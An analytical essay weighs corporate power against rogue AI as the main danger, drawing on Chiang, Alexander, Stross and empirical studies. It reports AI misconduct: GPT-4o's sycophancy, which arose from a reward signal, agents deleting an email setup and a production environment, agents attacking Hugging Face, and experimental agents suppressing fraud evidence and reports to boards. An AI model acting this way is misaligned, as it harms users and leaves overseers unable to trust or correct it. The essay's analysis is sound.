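# Is corporate power, rather than rogue machines, the main danger from AI?

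## What does the argument claim, and what would make it true?

The corporate-power argument is that the main danger from artificial intelligence (AI) is the added power it gives to the companies that own it. Its proponents, who include many scholars of AI ethics and critics on the political left, contrast this danger with the fear that an AI system could escape human control and act against people. The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026. Franzen recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that month from the AI company Anthropic and accused both it and its rival OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of gambling with people's lives.

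The same failure can fit either description. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users, feed their anger and urge them into impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a mostly technical explanation, in which the training process went wrong in a way that nobody intended. OpenAI trains a model by having it write responses, scoring them with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model towards the responses that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Results on its standard tests looked good, but it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the field's term for such flattery.

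Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, tell it as a decision. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the one that stood out in trials was a version that users were more likely to come back to daily. The rate of return had become an important measure for the product team. The team in charge of the chatbot's tone warned that this version felt off, and OpenAI released it anyway. It withdrew the update within days, but went back to a March version that was also sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. (Those cases cannot all belong to an update that lasted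 a few days.)

The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts. OpenAI also reports its testers' doubts and describes the launch as "the wrong call". The accounts differ over whether the fault lay in the reward signal or in the people who decided which metrics mattered.

### The terms of the dispute

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. They illustrate the difference with two invented programmers. Ted wants a résumé-screening program free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data, but the program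 infers race from names and addresses and still discriminates. This is a failure of direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what Mark asked.

AI researchers usually use "misalignment" to mean Ted's problem, an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control is more serious and means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Critics of the companies are mostly talking about Mark.

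A company can count as misaligned in the social sense. Korinek and Balwit use the word "agent" for anything usefully described as pursuing a goal, including a business whose goal may be to earn profits, without implying that it has a mind. A firm is misaligned when its pursuit of profit imposes costs on others, which economists call externalities. The AI safety paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) similarly notes that the pursuit of shareholder value sometimes distorts corporate incentives. It adds that even if companies bore the cost of the harm they now cause, the wider economy would still not be fully aligned with human values.

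*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who calls AI alignment "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". That problem is how shareholders get managers to serve them, which is a matter of direct alignment. The corporate-power argument is instead about the costs a firm can push onto others even when its managers serve its shareholders perfectly.

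From here on, "AI agent" refers only to an AI system that carries out many steps of a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. It is hard to say who is responsible for what such an agent does. *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break such agents. One researcher pressed an agent she did not own to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email setup. The email stayed on the server, and the agent's owner could not use the account until he reinstalled it. Both the owner, who had configured the agent, and the firm that supplied the underlying model had shaped its behaviour. Shapira and colleagues ask which of them should answer for the result, and say that they do not know.

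A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops the most capable general AI models. A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built it. One firm may be both, as Amazon says it is in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 complicates the ChatGPT story. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon denied that AI was to blame and said somebody had misconfigured the access controls. In this case, the company itself rejected the claim that a machine had gone wrong, and it blamed an employee's settings rather than executives' decisions.

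Two communities of researchers and campaigners argue over such cases. AI ethics grew from work on bias, labour and accountability, and AI safety grew from work on misalignment and catastrophe. The corporate-power argument is more closely associated with AI ethics, although parts of it also appear in safety papers.

### The argument in steps

Writers seldom lay the argument out in full. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

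1. AI multiplies what its owner can do.
2. The owners of the most powerful AI are companies, and companies have to pursue profit.
3. The existing checks on companies are weak.
4. An AI that acts independently of its owner is unlikely, or distant, or a product of corporate conduct in the first place.
5. So the company is the main danger.

The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), by veterans of social justice movements, presents premise 1 as a thought experiment about an AI that perfectly obeys a dictator, an intelligence agency or a profit-seeking corporation. The pseudonymous newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, gives a plainer example. Monitoring every phone call once meant paying people to listen, and AI can now do most of that work cheaply. The premise holds only if the AI obeys, because a system that ignored its owner would add nothing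 to the owner's power.

Premise 2 has a strong and a weak form. *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* (2025), a blog essay, gives the strong form, describing the most likely builder of a dangerous AI as a listed company with a legal duty to maximise shareholder value. The weak form requires only commercial pressure. OpenAI began as a non-profit and adopted a new for-profit structure only in October 2025, months after the sycophantic update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the pressure on it to its valuation, the billions it needed for staff, chips and data centres, and its rivals. That same October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that competitive pressure was the greatest they had ever seen, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

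For premise 3, critics point to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* says companies can do this without writing the rules themselves, because influence over which risks get attention and whose expertise counts may be enough. It cites the tobacco industry's efforts to weaken public health measures as a precedent. A September 2026 commentary in Common Dreams adds that many politicians own stock in the companies at the centre of the boom, so capture doesn't require a conspiracy. SE Gyges also distrusts the companies, but thinks the kind of supervision airlines and banks already face would deal with AI that nobody is watching. Gyges is far less hopeful about restraining a government that buys AI for surveillance.

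Premises 1 to 3 imply that the company is dangerous, but they could all be true even if a rogue machine were the bigger threat. Only premise 4 compares the company with anything else. It gives three alternative reasons, each of which leads to a different argument.

### Exclusive, priority and causal versions

In the exclusive version of the argument, companies are the danger and rogue machines are a fiction or a distraction. SE Gyges argues that rogue AI does not exist, because people can unplug AI systems, which depend on human labour and enormous amounts of electricity. On this account, the systems that have broken into other organisations' computers had instructions to hack and hit the wrong target. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, claims that corporations are orchestrating a panic to invite regulation that protects existing power. Evidence of that motive does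 little to show that rogue AI is a fiction, because a company can profit from a fear that is well founded.

The exclusive version would gain support if investigators kept tracing incidents to bad instructions and careless permissions, and if more capable models were reliably better at doing what people meant. It would be refuted by a well-documented case of an AI system pursuing a harmful goal nobody had given it and continuing after its operators tried to stop it. SE Gyges sets a stricter test, which requires an AI that can secure its own electricity, spare parts and guarded warehouse. That test looks too strict, since a system able to copy itself onto other people's computers would need none of these. Both sides cite the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company, as evidence for their view.

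In the priority version, both dangers may be real, but corporate power is nearer, larger or easier to act on. The Common Dreams commentary is a clear example. Its author is "increasingly worried" about autonomous agents and wants better monitoring and stronger safeguards, but still names the alliance of employees, investors, corporations and politicians as the collective to worry about most. Franzen's position is similar, but it isn't specifically about corporations. He fears people who use AI to oppress and kill other people more than he fears extinction, and those people could be generals or officials as well as executives.

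The priority version of the argument ranks dangers, so no single incident can settle it. The argument would be stronger with evidence that corporate harms are already large and growing, and that laws or public pressure reduce them without unacceptable drawbacks. The ranking would fail if loss of control over AI turned out to be both close and likely, or if no measure that restrained the companies affected that danger.

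In the causal version of the argument, corporate incentives would produce an AI that escapes control. *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* rejects the choice between fearing corporations and fearing rogue AI, and describes corporate misalignment as the cause of AI misalignment. It borrows from the writer Ted Chiang, who compared AI to a management consultancy. Two experiments bear on this claim. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), models rated identical scenarios as less severe when their instructions included an ordinary profit objective, and reported them to the company's board 13.9 percentage points less often. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), from McGill University, placed 16 leading models in a scenario as agents tasked with maximising a company's profit. In most instances, the agents suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect the firm.

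Neither result amounts to loss of control. The McGill agents sided with the company against everybody else, which is Mark's problem again. The finding about boards comes closer, because a board is supposed to be in charge, and an AI that filters the information that reaches it has begun to weaken the company's control over its own affairs. But an AI that makes fewer reports in a test is still far from one that nobody can stop.

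The causal version would also need cases in which a developer cut precautions under commercial pressure and its systems escaped control as a result. It would be much weaker if AI built without that pressure, for instance in a public laboratory, proved just as prone to misalignment. A weaker version holds that commercial pressure worsens the risk without being its source. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, lists racing between developers and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. The sycophantic update is compatible with both versions. Any developer who trained a model on users' approval might have produced a sycophantic one, but the attention to returning users helps explain why this one was released.

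A person cannot consistently hold both the exclusive version, in which an uncontrollable machine is fiction, and the causal version, in which corporate greed will produce one.

### Four meanings of "main"

People who agree on the facts may still rank the two dangers differently, because "main" can mean most probable, most severe, soonest or most preventable.

The most probable danger may not be the most severe. Somebody might think it nearly certain that companies will use AI to squeeze workers and customers, and put the chance of human extinction from AI at one in ten. Corporate power would then be the more probable danger and rogue machines the more severe one. Some insiders do believe the risk of extinction is about that high. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. This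 is a personal estimate, and the Common Dreams commentary questions whether such numbers mean anything, though it also challenges the idea that anyone should accept even a 3% chance.

Ranking risks by severity does not always put rogue machines above corporate power, however. Grey and Segerie sort risks into local harms, catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of humanity but allow recovery, and existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. They place extinction in the last group, along with a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. The severity of corporate power therefore depends on how far one expects it to go, from overcharging customers, which is near the bottom of the scale, to permanent rule by whoever owns the machines, which would be at the top.

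People on the left also disagree about how to judge which danger is the main one. According to Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?*, Senator Bernie Sanders discussed lost jobs, lonely teenagers, surveillance and disinformation at a symposium in April 2026, then ranked loss of control above them all. The essay accepts every danger on his list but disputes the order, arguing that the people who hold control now are frightening enough.

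Corporate power seems to be the more immediate danger, since products that companies chose to release have already harmed people. But Franzen reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. If he is right, timing barely distinguishes the two dangers.

The remaining question is preventability, where the policy disputes begin. Anyone who accepts premise 3 already thinks companies are hard to restrain, though they may still be easier targets than machines because they have addresses, accounts and directors whom a court can summon. Existential risks have the added difficulty, which Grey and Segerie stress, that nobody can learn from the first mistake. Some measures would address both dangers. The Progressive article calls for a moratorium on new facilities for training the largest models. It points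 out that such models need specialised chips, land, permits and grid connections, all of which a public authority can withhold from either a reckless company or an uncontrollable machine.

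## Are fears of superintelligence really fears of capitalism?

Anyone who holds the exclusive version has to explain why so many well-informed people fear something that supposedly cannot happen. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang proposed in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (BuzzFeed, December 2017) that technology executives assume a powerful machine would behave as their own companies do. Earlier that year Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had warned about superintelligence, an AI that would far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task.

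### The strawberry picker and the start-up

Musk's example was an AI whose job is to pick strawberries. It redesigns itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields to maximise output. Chiang thinks this sounds absurd to most people, and asks why so many technologists take it seriously.

Chiang argues that people in Silicon Valley already know organisations that work like the strawberry picker. A start-up aims to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and become a monopoly, whatever the damage to everyone else. When Uber needed more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He says superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician whose theorems are too abstract for humans to follow.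 He finds it revealing that Silicon Valley imagines a ruthless monopolist.

Chiang says the strawberry picker lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition. It can outwit all of humanity, yet it never considers whether its plan is a good idea. He used to find that odd, until it struck him that companies lack insight too. The people who run them are capable of it, but the market rewards them for replacing their own judgement of what is good with whatever sells. He also sees a similarity in the lack of outside control. People who predict an AI catastrophe assume that nobody will be able to switch the machine off, and internet companies had grown up with almost no regulation.

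Chiang concludes that executives have unconsciously attributed their own conduct to machines. He thinks their fear is probably genuine, because if it were a ploy to distract the public, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook should have been the loudest voice, and Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Chiang worries about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which had escaped antitrust action because they didn't raise prices for consumers. He wants companies to restrain themselves, and says they can do so without abandoning capitalism.

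If the market erodes the insight of the people who run companies, asking them to show more of it will probably achieve little.

### Companies as slow AIs

Other writers had the same thought, and three of them fill gaps in Chiang's version. Tim Maly, in *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013), explains how a company could do good for a long time and then stop. He starts from a thought experiment in which people press a button whenever an AI answers correctly, and the AI's goal is to collect button presses. It gives good answers until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have a machine press the button instead. (The thumbs-up ratings that helped make ChatGPT flatter its users worked like this button.) Maly suggests that profit may have worked the same way. On this view, companies long made money by inventing things people wanted, then became strong enough to reshape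 the world to suit themselves. He admits that he put the idea together hastily, and that the history of colonialism and racism makes it hard to say how much good the pursuit of profit ever did.

Jeremy Lent, in a 2017 article for Common Dreams, treats the corporation as a design that went wrong. Early charters limited investors' losses to the amount they had put in, so that they would fund risky voyages to Asia. With more to gain than to lose, people behaved recklessly, and after a run of frauds and a market crash England temporarily banned corporations in 1720. He thinks corporations later became harder for governments to shut down, as American states granted charters in perpetuity and the Supreme Court, in 1886, gave companies constitutional protection as persons. His remedy goes further than Chiang's appeal to conscience. States would grant charters only to companies that commit themselves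 to social and environmental goals as well as financial ones, and shareholders could sue a company that broke its own standards.

The phrase "slow AI" comes from another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. Stross separates a company's overt goal, such as making electric cars, from the goal all companies share of bringing in revenue. A company usually earns revenue by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it is easier to change its surroundings so that money arrives regardless, for instance by lobbying for laws that favour cars over trams.

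Stross also attributes regulators' failures to regulatory capture and to regulatory lag, in which a technology changes faster than the rules. The European requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s but arrived in 2011, by which time sites had other ways of tracking people. Uber had been operating for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

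Chiang later shifted his focus from what AI resembles to what companies do with it. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that he said in a podcast interview that most fears about technology are really fears of how capitalism will use it against us. His 2023 New Yorker essay compared AI to the consultancy McKinsey. A consultancy's clients stay in control. Managers hire it to help them do things they already wanted to do, such as cutting jobs, and can blame its advice when people object. The comparison supports premise 1 of the corporate-power argument, that AI multiplies what its owner can do, without relying on a theory about what executives secretly fear.

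### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered the BuzzFeed essay in January 2018. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, he begins by agreeing that companies and superintelligent machines are both optimisation processes, meaning systems that push relentlessly towards one result. Evolution pushes towards reproductive fitness, politics towards electability and capitalism towards money. Alexander says Facebook's employees know that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

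He rejects the step from this likeness to the conclusion that fears of AI are absurd. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, for good physical reasons, but it doesn't follow that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. If anything, the existence of stars shows that fusion is possible.

He is also unconvinced by the claim of projection. As a psychiatrist, he is reluctant to diagnose it in patients he doesn't know very well, let alone in a whole region of California. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. Such stories are also too easy to invent. One could say that physicists came to believe in stars that swallow everything around them because Einstein's fame drew money away from the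 humanities, but black holes exist whatever anyone's motives were. Similarly, if Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, Hollywood's real problem with sexual harassment is not evidence about whether they are right.

Alexander also traces the fear to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, rather than to Silicon Valley. He says that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before the billionaires did. This counts against Chiang's claim that Silicon Valley created the devil it fears. Projection might still help explain why executives find the story convincing, but it cannot explain the whole fear, since Hawking shared it without running a start-up.

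Alexander is right about the logic. A similarity between companies and machines cannot show that dangerous machines will never exist, and the motive behind a fear cannot determine whether the fear is correct. But his post gives no reason to expect a dangerous AI, as some of his readers complained. He told one of them that he would answer Chiang's argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one. That was a little unfair, because Chiang's BuzzFeed essay contains at least three such arguments, although none is strong.

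One argument is that superintelligence could take almost any form. A reader of Alexander's blog replied that this is no comfort, because if there are a billion possible forms, nothing suggests that most would be safe to live beside. Another reader said that even a superintelligence resembling an unworldly mathematician might want the atoms in people's bodies to build itself a bigger brain.

Another argument is that a truly intelligent machine would see that its plan was foolish. Chiang's own account of companies undermines this. If a company full of reflective people can act as though nobody in it had questioned its goals, then being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee dropping it. A machine could understand that its makers never wanted a planet covered in strawberries and still keep planting them.

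The third argument is about what AI could do in 2017. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, had become the world's best Go player in days by playing against itself, but its methods were of little use in the physical world, and Chiang thought a robot that could scramble eggs in a stranger's kitchen was a long way off. This is at least the right kind of argument, because it concerns what machines can do. But it has aged badly, because a dangerous AI may need only a network connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not use a robot. Olsen reports that Chiang made a longer case of the same kind in the New Yorker in 2021, arguing that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. If he is right, his argument supports the exclusive version, which the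 theory of projection did not.

Several of Alexander's readers defended Chiang by saying that he was writing about capitalism and had only borrowed the billionaires' fear to describe it. Most of the essay holds up on that reading. Alexander agrees with its account of how a company's incentives override what its employees know, and the essay's complaint about Google, Facebook and Amazon rests on evidence about those companies. But the defence doesn't cover Chiang's claim that the fear fails to reflect a real threat. A likeness between superintelligence and capitalism isn't enough to show that.

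He remarks in passing that it is ironic that people hope to give a superintelligent AI the right goals when society has failed to do so with Facebook and Amazon. He meant this as a criticism of misplaced effort, but it is also a reason to worry about AI. If executives do assume that a winner stops at nothing, people with that assumption will choose the goals of the most powerful systems. So if executives are projecting, that would count in favour of the causal version of the corporate-power argument and against the exclusive one.

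### One comparison, opposite conclusions

Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, used the comparison to calm fears of machines before Chiang did. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small, and wrote that people were overlooking corporations, which were artificial agents already among them. He wanted rules to make these agents behave as responsible members of society.

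Other computer scientists start from the same comparison and end up more afraid of machines. Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, calls governments and corporations "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" that people designed to serve the common good and that developed goals of their own. He expects thinking machines to be ambitious as well, and smarter than people. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, is quoted in the NZ Herald as saying that the fossil fuel industry is in effect an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising profit, "and it has won". He means this almost literally, since he defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, and counts corporations as agents. He concludes that people should stop giving machines fixed objectives and build them to be uncertain about what people want, so that they defer to correction.

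Both groups accept that a company can pursue a badly chosen goal and resist correction. Kuipers and Chiang conclude that we should worry about companies instead of machines, but this also requires machines with bad goals to be impossible or remote. Hillis and Russell expect trouble from machines, which assumes that an AI would share what makes companies hard to correct and lack what keeps them in check. Comparing companies to AI doesn't establish either assumption. Stross partly agrees with both groups. He dismisses self-improving superintelligence as a disguised religion, but he also says that the laws that work poorly against companies would work even worse against "true AIs", because these would change too fast.

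Some people find the comparison between superintelligence and companies reassuring about both, since companies have chased profit for centuries without wiping out humanity. Stross's history of the car gives this view some support. In the 1930s, turn signals and brakes on all four wheels were optional, and governments later forced manufacturers to make cars far safer. But this took decades, and by his figure road accidents still kill about one and a quarter million people a year. Regulators could learn from each failure because no single crash could wipe out humanity.

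### How far the likeness goes

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways of being superintelligent: thinking faster than people, thinking better than people, and combining many minds. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on the subject, companies come closest to the third. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because it can split such work among many people in parallel. But it cannot write an operating system in a minute, however many people it hires, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

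This difference in speed supports those who use the comparison to raise alarm. A company has to hold meetings and wait for people to read things, but it can still act faster than the law adapts for years, as Uber did. A machine that acted in seconds would leave regulators far less time.

AI also has an advantage over companies because it can be copied. A company grows by hiring, and extra people bring diminishing returns on any problem that needs one very good idea. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten ideas will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Somebody in charge must also recognise the best idea. A developer can copy its best AI system exactly, without training each copy, and run as many copies as its chips allow. Governments can restrict access to chips, which offers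 some reassurance. Identical copies share the same flaws, so a single fault could appear everywhere at once, though a single correction could also be applied to every copy.

Companies are far less single-minded than the strawberry-picking AI. Stross notes that they pursue their overt goal, profit, new markets and the wishes of whoever is in charge, all at once. Executives hold back because they fear prosecution or want a quiet life, and no employee wants to die for the company's goal. So Lent's claim that the corporation is already devouring humanity "in just the way they fear" overstates the likeness. An AI that pursued one goal without hesitation would be more dangerous than any company, but AI systems may turn out to be as muddled as companies, in which case this difference would be no reason to fear them more.

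Critics of the companies have a better case when it comes to staff. A company depends on employees who can refuse orders, and an AI system depends on people to supply its electricity and repair its hardware. As long as AI systems need people for this, a machine acting alone is in a weak position, while a company that owns the same machine can pay for what it needs, which is a reason to focus on watching the company.

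The law also treats corporations and AI systems very differently. Lent complains that a corporation cannot go to prison and is in theory immortal. In practice, companies die quite often. According to Stross, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, mostly because companies acquire each other. A court can also fine a company, seize its assets or jail its directors. An AI system has no money to lose and no career to protect, so a threat of punishment can work only through the people or companies responsible for it. That is a good argument for regulating companies while they still control their systems. If they lose control, threatening the owner no longer changes what the machine does, which supports the fear of rogue machines.

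The hardest case for either use of the comparison is a firm in which software makes most of the decisions and does most of the work, with a few people as owners and directors. Stross thought in 2017 that companies were already heading this way, keeping each employee only until a program could do the job more efficiently. Such a firm would act faster than an ordinary company. It could put a copy of its best manager in every department, and the copies might agree with one another more readily than human managers do. It would have few employees who could refuse an order. But it would still have a company's bank account, contracts and legal standing, so it could hire people for anything that software couldn't do. Its speed, its ability to copy managers and its small staff support the alarming use of the comparison, and its unity of purpose may too.

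Liability is the exception, because courts could still act against the firm through its accounts and directors, and a state could cancel its registration. These powers would be weaker than they are now. Directors who no longer made the decisions might be unable to explain or reverse them, and the firm could do a great deal of damage during the years a court can take to rule.

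## Does worry about rogue AI draw attention away from companies?

Chiang thought that executives sincerely fear superintelligence. For many critics of the companies, the executives' sincerity hardly matters, because a sincere fear can distract from a company's conduct as effectively as a fake one. People who hold the priority version of the corporate-power argument can also make this distraction claim, since a danger can be real and still get more than its share of attention.

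### What the critics claim

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it within days. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected in a statement that the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation, published three days after the letter.

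They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals, and that the letter ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also complained that describing an AI system as a mind shifts blame away from its builders, who are accountable for what it does. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' outputs. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell added that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

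O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, in the magazine Noema, extends the complaint about attention to money and law. He contrasts a hypothetical superintelligence with Amazon warehouse workers, whose handheld devices calculate their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. He argues that governments set up taskforces on superintelligence while the laws that protect these workers fall behind.

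Stoller (2026) wrote *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He accuses AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" over the preceding month, just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. He concedes that the technology is improving and that some dangerous events have happened. He mainly criticizes the companies for wanting to set their own rules.

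These complaints combine several claims. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) separates three: that people come to accept present harms as the price of averting an apocalypse, that money and policy attention go to the wrong problems, and that dominant firms capture regulation by posing as the only credible guardians of safety. Each could be true without the others, so they need separate tests.

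### Do people care less about present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

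As expected, the headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 points, perhaps because a frightening story about AI makes all of AI look worse. In the third experiment, ratings for present harms rose by 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

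One result did favour the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Regardless of what they had read, people in the third experiment thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

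*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, goes too far in concluding from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

There are two reasons for her caution. First, a person filling in a rating scale can rate both dangers highly, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments compared people who had read about existential threats with people who had read nothing, whereas in practice a story about extinction may replace one about warehouse workers. Second, officials' attention is different from the public's. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to an editorial in which Nature urged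 people to stop talking about AI doomsday, notes that the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street by 2023.

The other gap is more serious for the question of corporate power. Among present harms, participants worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and somebody can worry about all of these without thinking about who owns the systems. The DAIR Institute statement raised the concern that people would blame the machine instead of its builders. A participant's rating of how likely AI is to spread misinformation doesn't show whom that participant blames. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, from September 2026, describes the worry as an "accountability sink", a device for passing responsibility along until it disappears. An experiment could test this by showing only some people headlines about superintelligence, then asking everyone who should pay for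 the damage after an AI system breaks into a company's network.

Until September 2026 there was also some reason to doubt that warnings about extinction could hold the public's attention long enough to distract it from companies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on extinction had failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Then Coxon's posts drew more than 110 million views, by Stoller's count. But much of what followed was about companies. The Contrarian welcomed the fact that more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation. Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, used the occasion to ask what three AI chief executives stood to gain. Stoller condemned the panic, but it also gave him the occasion for his own essay. A few essays cannot show what millions of readers took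 away, but they show that a scare about machines can give critics of the companies a larger audience.

### Do research and money move away from them?

If worry about rogue AI were drawing attention away from research on present harms, we would expect that research to be shrinking or at least falling behind. The best count of papers comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them by keyword and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,959 used only ethics terms, 2,874 only safety terms, and 609 both.

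So there was as much ethics research as safety research at these conferences. The comparison slightly overstates ethics research's share, because two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics and only one specialises in safe and secure AI. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears. The comparison also can't show how much ethics research there would have been if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

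Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who writes with whom, and they report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, safety or ethics. The figure would be about half if specialists chose their co-authors without regard to field. The separation is real, but the 83.1% seems to leave out authors who had used terms from both fields, who make up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They give the share of same-field collaborations as 73.5% for safety specialists and 68.2% for ethics specialists, and those two percentages produce exactly 83.1% if one counts only collaborations between specialists.

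They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the fields. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few people with very many co-authors. Five steps from co-author to co-author connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is better evidence of distance between the fields.

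None of this shows that one field takes anything from the other. Two groups that seldom write together might compete for the same students and grants, or they might ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, argue that the division increasingly shapes which risks governments and firms prioritise. If they are right, the division itself could lead governments and firms to neglect the risks that either group studies.

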